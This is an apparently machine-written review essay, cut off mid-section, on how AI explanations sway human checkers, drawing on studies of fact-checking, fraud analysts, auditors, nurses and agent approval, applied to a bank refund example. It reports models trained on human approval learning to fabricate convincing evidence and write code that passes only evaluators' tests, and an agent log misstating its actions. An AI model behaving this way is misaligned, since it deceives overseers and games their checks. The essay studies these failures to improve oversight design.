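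### An explanation or the passages behind it

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They gave 80 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) 20 claims each and asked which were true. Half the claims were true, and their writers had tried to make them hard to judge.

One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw a verdict and a short explanation that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written from the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

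The model's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when the verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
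| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people scored about the same with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and they took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't treating the two differently.

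Suppose a bank's checkers had the same success rates with 1,000 refund proposals, 50 of them wrong. Checkers who read explanations would decide correctly 84% of the time, compared with 78% for checkers who read the documents. But they would approve about 33 of the wrong refunds, while those who read the documents would approve about 23. The packet with explanations would have the higher overall score despite its higher unsafe approval rate because most proposals are sound.

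Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly fix the problem. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but when the explanation was wrong they judged only 43% of claims correctly, not significantly better than the 35% for people who saw the explanation alone. Each group had only 16 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

Many people who trusted the explanation said it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. Those who overruled a wrong explanation without seeing the passages most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself.

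### The verdict and the reasons for it

In this experiment, the people who read only passages saw no verdict. The explanation may therefore have swayed its readers partly through its verdict of "true" or "false", regardless of the reasons that followed.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's feedback and could change their ratings. Some people saw only a verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older model. For false headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added 0.32.

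The verdict had a larger effect than the rationale. An agent's proposal to refund £180 is already a verdict, so deleting the rationale would remove only some of the pressure on the checker. The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do, but this is less certain because the researchers did not preregister that comparison.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't support the verdict. But this wouldn't help with the £180 refund, where the agent's reasoning is sound apart from the June refunds it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which planted errors in models' reasoning, found that readers often missed omissions. It suggests this may be partly because readers fill in a missing step themselves. Readers' trust also depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's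 answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) showed every participant a model's answer, with or without an explanation and sources. When the model's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 21.8% of the time if they saw only that answer, and 17.2% of the time if they also saw an explanation. The explanation also made participants rely more on correct answers.

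Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern before chatbots were common. Their 1,626 participants judged reviews of beers or books, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would help little. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was right, and did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

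The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, an explanation of its answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and seeing obvious mistakes may have led them to rely on the AI less.

The researchers took the explanations for the LSAT questions from a test preparation book and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers. Since no AI wrote these explanations, a well-written note from a human maker could presumably mislead a checker in the same way.

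### Training for approval

The models in these experiments are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes. But a checker may find the remaining mistakes harder to spot, partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. This rewards correct outputs only to the extent that the raters can tell they are correct.

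In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For questions about a long passage, evaluators saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to judge the answer. For programming problems, they had ten minutes and could run the model's code.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
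|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' actual accuracy. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

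After training, the models' arguments contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Readers in Si and colleagues' study had used contradictions more often than any other clue to reject wrong explanations. The models also picked out fragments of the passage that supported a wrong answer, which made it harder to check even against the source. In programming, they wrote code that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to write but failed on other inputs.

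The models were small, and the evaluators might have done better with more time, but the experiment should still worry a bank that wants to train its agent on checkers' decisions. If the bank rewards the agent for each approval, the agent can increase its reward by becoming either more accurate or more convincing. Wen and colleagues found that models misled people far less when rewarded for correct answers instead. The equivalent for a bank would be to base the reward on what reconciliation later shows about the payment.

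Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found that people who couldn't verify a model's answer were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct, if they saw the model's reasoning steps or an explanation written afterwards. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only predictions relied on good ones more than bad ones. Explanations increased reliance overall but made people less able to tell good predictions from bad, and accuracy didn't improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, so the time a checker spends on a proposal is weak evidence of a careful check.

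*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The study covered political attitudes and charitable giving, not approvals of an AI agent's actions.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Some researchers think these results occur because the explanations are hard to check. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough.

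Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, through five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

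The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were hard to solve without help. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right") were no better than a suggestion with no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze.

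In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But software that can mark an error this way could also reject the answer without asking anyone. The result therefore shows that people act on an obvious error, but not that they would find one the software had missed.

The same reasoning applies to a bank checker. Suppose 5% of refund proposals are wrong, and each missed error takes the checker 40 minutes to correct later. A check that finds every error saves an average of two minutes per proposal (5% of 40). Checking a letter, an email and several ledger screens might take six minutes, so a checker who wants to save time will skip it. If one screen lists every charge and refund and the check takes one minute, the check saves time overall.

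A rationale can affect this calculation by making the check quicker, for example by giving the date of each charge so the checker can find it in the ledger. It can also make the checker believe errors are rarer than they are. If the checker thinks only 1% of proposals are wrong, the expected saving falls to 24 seconds, and even the one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. The checker may also bear little of the cost of a wrong refund, in which case the bank has more reason than the checker to want the check done.

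*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier experiments. Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and these are the only five in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone. The other 24 include results from experiments on lending and fraud detection, where the explanations showed which factors had influenced the AI but not whether its answer was right.

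The perfect fit is suspicious because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged which explanations allowed verification. Their account still makes useful predictions. They expect that if someone has to find the nearest of three exits, seeing the route to one won't help much, because the other two might be closer, but seeing the shortest route to each will. In the £180 refund, the agent's list of twelve charges is like the route to one exit, and the ledger's full list of charges and refunds is like the routes to all three.

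### Newer evidence for explanations

The idea that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough is still in use. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) starts from this premise, which may also explain why explanations did better in two recent experiments than the earlier results would suggest.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with an AI's help. Those who saw explanations from a language model scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction and 55.5% for those who saw explanations by experts. People who saw the model's explanations were also the most likely to recover from a wrong prediction, although they did so less than half the time.

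This is the best evidence that a good explanation can lead people to approve more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues found a different result with expert explanations on the same exam, so newer models may explain better. But an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text, while a refund proposal may leave out an entry the checker needs to judge it.

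The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the other experiment, by Warren and colleagues. People decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim and could click to open two passages of evidence. Explanations did not increase overreliance. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

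Si and colleagues provided ten passages averaging 188 words each. Two passages are much quicker to read, so the effort of checking could explain the difference in results. The result supports packets that put a small amount of relevant evidence one click away. But people who know they are in a fact-checking study may open more evidence than a checker reviewing the hundredth refund of the day, especially if the previous 99 were fine.

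### Deciding before seeing the advice

A bank could also have checkers form their own view before seeing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think harder about an AI's advice. In the other two, people waited 30 seconds for the advice or had to click to see it. The 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

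When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation followed the suggestion 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three other designs, people followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so even with the better designs, people did much worse with the wrong advice than with no AI.

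The designs did not improve accuracy across all the meals, and people found them more complex. When the advice was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A bank that chose its approval screen by asking checkers which they preferred could easily choose a worse one.

The researchers found no significant difference among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. For payments, though, deciding first has an advantage over a delay because it gives software a separate figure to compare with the proposed payment. A checker who adds up the shop owner's charges and refunds from the ledger would enter £120, and software could flag the mismatch with the agent's £180. In the Revlon case, if a checker had entered $7.8 million as the expected total, software could have compared it with the $901.7 million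 about to leave.

The separate figure is useful only if the checker works from the ledger, because adding up the twelve charges in the agent's packet will give the same £180. The checker also has to repeat much of the maker's work, so a bank might require a separate figure only for large payments and a random sample of small ones.

### Arguments on both sides

Si and colleagues found that showing people the case for and against a claim reduced overreliance on the model. When the model's single explanation was wrong, people who saw both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only that explanation. But when the explanation was right, seeing both sides cut accuracy from 87% to 73%. If the same happened in a bank, checkers would approve fewer wrong refunds but refuse more refunds that customers are owed.

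People who saw arguments for and against a claim did no better than people who read the passages. Many went with the argument that seemed more convincing, and the model could argue well for a false claim by inventing a fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model correctly wrote that he ranked fifth when arguing against the claim, but wrote that he ranked third when arguing for it, which misled some people. Readers needed a way to check the actual ranking, which a second argument doesn't provide.

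Bansal and colleagues also found no significant difference in overall accuracy between explaining the AI's top answer and explaining its top two. They tried giving the second explanation only when the AI had low confidence. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to work out the right one.

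An agent that wrote the case against its own £180 refund might question whether the waiver letter was still valid, but it would miss the June refunds anyway. The extra argument would give the checker more to read and might make the agent's work look more thorough than it was.

### Sources without prose

There is better evidence for showing people sources without an explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who saw a wrong answer with only sources answered correctly 31.8% of the time, compared with 23.1% for sources plus an explanation and 17.2% for only an explanation. But sources alone did less to help people rely on correct answers, and most people still got the question wrong when the model did.

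Si and colleagues' participants also took a minute and a half longer per claim when they read source passages instead of an explanation. At that rate, checking 1,000 refund proposals would take an extra 25 hours. If a bank replaces explanations with source passages but doesn't hire more checkers, its checkers may start skimming.

It could save some of that time by showing a short table from the ledger instead of a stack of documents. In any format, sources help only if they contain the relevant fact. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the needed evidence for nearly a fifth of the claims, and people who relied on them were much less accurate on those claims.

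## Experiments with professional checkers

Few of the people in the experiments on explanations did the task for a living. Fraud analysts, auditors and nurses miss many errors too, even though they check things every working day and should know what an error looks like and how far to trust a colleague or a computer. In two experiments, professional fraud analysts approved at least half of the fraudulent transactions, whatever help they had. Nurses who checked medicines alone in a simulation missed a third of the planted errors.

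### Fraud analysts with a score and an explanation

An online retailer uses a model to score each card payment for fraud risk. It approves payments with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts review 1,300 uncertain transactions from the retailer's records.

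The analysts first saw only the transaction data, such as the addresses and payment history. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had most influenced the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The researchers tried LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods of calculating this list.

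With data alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time. Adding the score cut this to 51%, about as good as guessing, since half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent. When explanations were added to the score, the analysts were right 57% to 60% of the time. The explanations seemed to undo some of the harm done by the score, but the analysts still did best with the data alone.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and reached a different conclusion. Each condition used 500 transactions that the analyst had not seen before, 15% of them fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue. Analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague. The researchers counted escalated cases as correct but added ten minutes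 for each one.

They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed facts picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time per case, 2022 | Revenue lost to errors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 seconds | 77% | 79 seconds | 9.5% |
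| Data and score | 51% | 45 seconds | 82% | 51 seconds | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 seconds | 81–83% | 58–67 seconds | 9.7–11.6% |
| Data, score and random facts | Not tested | Not tested | 83% | 56 seconds | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | Not tested | Not tested | 81% | 62 seconds | 9.7% |

In 2022 the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Fewer escalations would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved. The explanations slowed the analysts down again without improving their decisions.

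### Why the conclusion changed

Because the two samples contain different shares of fraud, an analyst who approves everything would be right 50% of the time in the 2021 sample and 85% of the time in the 2022 one. That 85% is higher than the accuracy in every condition of the later experiment.

If only 15% of the 2021 sample had been fraudulent, and the analysts had approved the same percentages of fraudulent and genuine transactions, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Data alone would no longer have ranked first, even though the analysts would have been no better or worse at recognizing fraud.

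The score would still come last, so the mix of cases doesn't explain why the score helped in 2022. The analysts may have judged differently when fraud was as rare as in their normal work. Chance could also have played a part, since the 2021 experiment tested the score on only 200 transactions. Jesus and colleagues counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and the harm from the score only just qualified, at 8%. The improvement from explanations didn't qualify, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant.

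The researchers also changed the measure of success. Accuracy treats every error as equally bad, but approving a stolen card costs a retailer more than rejecting a good one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the share of possible revenue that the analysts' errors lost:

Revenue lost = (3 × value of fraud approved + 0.8 × value of genuine orders rejected) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

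A genuine order counts for four times its price because the customer will probably come back and spend another three times as much. Rejecting a genuine order costs an expected 0.8 times its price. Half of these customers pay with another card, so the expected loss on the sale is 0.5 times the price, and a 10% chance of losing the future spending adds 0.3. The researchers estimated some of these weights from the retailer's data and others from what the analysts told them.

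Analysts who saw LIME explanations had the highest accuracy of any condition (83.2%) but also the highest losses (11.6%). They rejected few genuine orders but approved 61% of the fraud. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have picked the condition with the highest losses, although the extra loss was not statistically significant.

A bank also has to choose how much weight to give each kind of error. Paying out a loan drawdown to a fraudster could lose the bank the whole amount, while holding a valid one for an hour might require only an apology. But if the borrower needs the money to complete a purchase that day, the delay could be expensive.

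### More confidence without better decisions

Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the analysts after each decision how confident they were. The analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score and 27% to 36% with the genuine explanations. They also rated the information more highly when it included an explanation. Yet with explanations they escalated about as many cases as with the score alone, and their decisions were no better.

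Genuine explanations may have led the analysts to approve more fraudulent transactions. They approved 51% of them with the score alone and 60% to 62% with genuine explanations. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the difference could be due to chance.

When the explanations were fake, the analysts rated the information much lower and felt less confident, but their decisions were about as good as with genuine explanations. One analyst said that when an explanation made no sense, it was quicker to stop using it.

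In both experiments, the analysts saw data first, then scores, then explanations, so practice or boredom may have affected the later results. The sample of three analysts was also very small, though it included every fraud specialist at the partner organization. The analysts asked for explanations they could easily verify against other parts of the data, and one wanted all the important points in a single window. Fok and Weld's argument about verification would predict this request, which a list of influences on a score does little to meet.

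### Auditors and the memos they review

Audit review is closer to checking a maker's written rationale. A junior auditor examines part of a company's accounts and records the evidence and conclusions in workpapers, which a more senior auditor reviews. The junior wants the reviewer to accept the work, and the reviewer knows this because they have usually done the junior's job.

In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) gave auditors a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay what it owed. Some memos presented the evidence neutrally, while others emphasized the evidence that supported the writer's conclusion and played down the rest. The auditors relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

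This result is better than most of those with lay readers, but a reviewer can rely less on a memo without finding its error. A reviewer who discounts every slanted memo will also discount some sound conclusions, which in a bank would lower the legitimate approval rate. Neutral memos can also be wrong, and the reviewers relied on those more.

Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, looked at whether reviewers could find errors when they might expect the writer to dress up the work, which they call "stylization". They separated errors in the conclusion from errors in the documentation, and varied which kind the writer had focused on avoiding. Reviewers' sensitivity to stylization helped them in some conditions and hindered them in others. Perhaps a reviewer who expects a certain kind of polish looks hard for the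 errors it usually hides and pays less attention elsewhere.

So knowing the writer's motive gave reviewers only partial protection, and in practice they may not think about it much. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors tailored their own workpapers to their reviewers, but weaker evidence that they noticed when others tailored workpapers for them.

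A reviewer can also pick up a writer's opinion when the writer isn't trying to persuade. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) reports an experiment in which reviewers learned that the auditor had found the client's controller, a senior accountant, either extremely pleasant or arrogant and condescending. The difference could lead to widely different recommendations. An AI agent might influence a checker in a similar way by describing a customer as "long-standing and cooperative" in a note about a refund.

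### When a thorough memo misleads

A bank could try to prevent slanted notes by having the maker fill in a structured form, with evidence for and against under each heading. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) tested a similar approach using the case of a real company that had suffered a fraud. Auditors assessed whether the company's control environment (its management's general approach to preventing errors and fraud) was likely to prevent fraud.

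Some auditors wrote a "supporting" memo, some a "balanced" memo, and some a "component" memo, which took each part of the task in turn and gave the important positive and negative evidence. The auditors who wrote component memos thought the company's controls were *more* likely to prevent fraud than the other two groups did, even though the component memo sounds the most thorough. The form of the memo also affected the judgements of the auditors who reviewed the work.

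The likely reason is that most facts about a company are reassuring, even when fraud is present. Going through the components one by one led the auditors to write down more of these facts, so the few bad signs were mixed in with more reassuring ones. In a later experiment with similar memos, reviewers with more experience of the task compensated better for this effect.

The £180 refund has the same problem. An agent could fill in a form with five true statements: the customer's identity is confirmed, the waiver letter is genuine, the account is open, the charges match the letter, and the amount is within the branch's limit. Even if the agent also mentioned a possible earlier refund in June, a checker might see five ticks and one query, although the amount the bank owes depends on the answer to that query. The form should put facts that would change the amount first and give them more weight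 than facts that are true of nearly every refund.

### Independent and primed checks by nurses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse works out whether the drug and dose are right without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, so the second nurse only has to agree. For example, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say, "That's five milliliters, isn't it?"

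In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks for so many medicines. Part of the evidence comes from a 2021 study in which Westbrook and other researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one.

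| What happened when the policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The researchers compared what they saw with the patients' records to find errors. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing, so the rates are high. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The second nurse's part in a double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

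Time pressure explains some of the priming. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to following the rules. Familiarity contributes too. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse who had given the same dose for three shifts said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A primed check was a quick way to get the two signatures the hospital required.

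Nurses can discuss the right detail and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step, but neither recognized it as wrong.

### What watching nurses can and can't establish

The Sydney study shows how nurses check medicines while other patients are waiting, a pressure that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. If the observers' presence affected the nurses, it probably made them follow the policy more closely than usual.

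The study is weaker evidence about what double checks achieve. The researchers didn't randomly assign which doses would get one, so the 231 doses without a complete check may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the error rate. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them and the researchers grouped them with primed checks in the analysis.

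Where the policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Perhaps a check works better when a nurse asks for it because something seems uncertain. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and the researchers' adjustments may not have removed all such differences.

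Other research on double checking is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, most of them observational, and Westbrook counts it as one of two reviews that found little or no reliable evidence of a benefit. An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months, though other changes in the unit could have affected that result.

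Westbrook and colleagues then tested independent checks in a randomized simulation with 82 nurses and 640 opportunities to catch an error. Nurses who checked alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 78%. Only experienced nurses benefited, catching 63% alone and 82.5% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

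The less experienced nurses did worse as the first of two checkers than they did alone. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when they worked in pairs. The pairs' combined results were better overall, so this figure may refer to each nurse's individual performance.

### How a bank checker's job differs

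A check based on an approval packet is nearly always primed, because the checker sees the proposed amount before working out what it should be. At Citibank, the maker also told the checker by email where the principal was going. Recording two names against each payment shows a bank that two people took part, but not whether the second worked anything out.

The nurses had the syringe and the patient's chart in front of them, while a bank checker may have only what the agent chose to attach. But a bank can automate some checks. Software can compare every proposed refund with the ledger in a fraction of a second, whereas a comparable check might take a nurse five minutes. The checker's time is better spent on questions software can't settle, such as whether an ambiguous letter waives a fee.

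The fraud analysts also had an advantage over many bank checkers, because their transaction data came from the retailer's systems and not from the model that scored the transactions. They still missed half of the fraud, but criminals try to make fraudulent orders look genuine, and the model had already removed the easiest cases. Nobody has disguised the June refunds, so a checker who sees them in the ledger should do much better. Staying attentive may be the harder problem, because wrong refunds are probably far rarer than fraud was in the analysts' queue, where it made up 15% of cases.

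The analysts told the researchers that in their normal work they regularly received feedback on cases they had got wrong. The experiment didn't provide this. Bank checkers can learn from such feedback only if someone finds the errors they approve.

Audit reviewers know roughly what a junior colleague wants and can look for signs of it. This may not help much with an AI agent, whose prose can look neutral whether or not the agent has left something out. Humans wrote the memos in the audit experiments, so the results don't show how reviewers would respond to a language model's notes.

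A second human approver could also make the first less careful, if bank staff loaf as the less experienced nurses did. The second approver would be worth paying for only if they checked something separately and had enough experience to do it well.

The agent wouldn't have asked for a closer review of the £180 refund, even if the bank had copied the optional checks and told it to ask when uncertain. Independent checks on a random sample of refunds would catch some errors of this kind and let the bank estimate its unsafe approval rate.

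## Experiments on approving agents' actions

The fraud analysts, auditors and nurses checked the work of colleagues or of a scoring model. In newer experiments, people review what a language-model agent plans to do, is about to do or has done, which is closer to a bank checker's new job. Participants accepted many wrong actions because the agent's steps looked sensible. They did better when the screen showed more facts, but it is less certain that arranging the same facts better also helps.

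### Trusting a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent built on GPT-3.5 and six everyday tasks to complete in a simulation. Two tasks were financial. One was to buy 10,000 euros with US dollars and then sell 5,000 US dollars for euros, and the other was to repay $12,000 of credit card debt from savings. The remaining four were booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

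The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task, then converted each main step into one action, such as a payment. About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. About half of each group also had to approve or correct every action before the agent moved on. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

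Three of the plans had flaws. The table shows how many people trusted them in the two groups that couldn't edit plans, and how often the agent got the right result when nobody could intervene.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | People who trusted it | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Put both transactions under one main step | 80–89% | 0% |
| Card repayment | Had no step to look up the full card number | 79–89% | 78% |
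| Television repair | Had a last step that matched none of the agent's tools | 90–97% | 44% |

On average, these participants trusted both the flawed plans and the sound plans 87% of the time, so their trust did not indicate which plans had flaws.

Trusting the card repayment plan was fairly reasonable, since the agent usually completed the task. The currency exchange is the clearest failure. The plan listed both transactions, so anyone who compared it with the request would have found nothing missing. But the agent could perform only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this one-action limit to the people who could edit plans.

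Citibank's staff made a similar mistake with the Revlon payment. The note described the right outcome, but the software did something else. A list of the actions the agent's software was about to perform would have shown one purchase and no sale.

He and colleagues think the flawed plans passed because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The agent wrote sound and flawed plans in the same tidy format, so participants couldn't use the format to tell them apart.

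### Editing the agent's work

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. The currency plan needed a step to be split, but only 10% to 13% of these participants ended up with both transactions done correctly.

Their edits also made sound plans worse. For the alarms, the agent got the right result 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it. Banks that let checkers correct a proposal instead of rejecting it may face the same risk. A checker who changes the amount becomes the maker of a new payload, and someone else should check it.

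Approving each action separately helped in one task, though most people still ended up with a wrong result. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who had to approve each action had a chance to reject that itinerary, and 23% of their trips came out right, compared with 3% to 6% for people who didn't have to.

Approval of a plan is therefore weak evidence that the resulting payment will be correct. Across the experiment, about a third of the runs with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong value. A checker who approves "refund the waived fees" has not approved a payment of £180, so the bank should ask for approval again once the agent has filled in the payment details.

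Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5. Also, the participants were answering a question about trust, which is a weaker commitment than releasing a bank's money.

### Reading a log of the agent's steps

A checker can also review the agent's work afterwards by reading its trace, the record of its reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

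In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could watch the browser, read the agent's trace or take over. Working with the agent, they got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The one failed pizza order shows, on a small scale, the problem a bank checker faces. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it, although the interface also included a live view of the browser, where they could have counted the items.

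For the aquarium passes, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six of the twelve attempts and estimated it instead. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. An estimated figure in a refund calculation would look just as ordinary unless the packet marked it as an estimate.

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, whether the agent had met them, and what the agent had assumed.

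| Summary | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Right answers that people judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Each summary came with different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the questions were. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. They most often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow the same steps as a careful person and still read the wrong number in one of them, and a flowchart of the steps won't show that error.

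### Faster and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong.

The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in terms of how much individual results vary:

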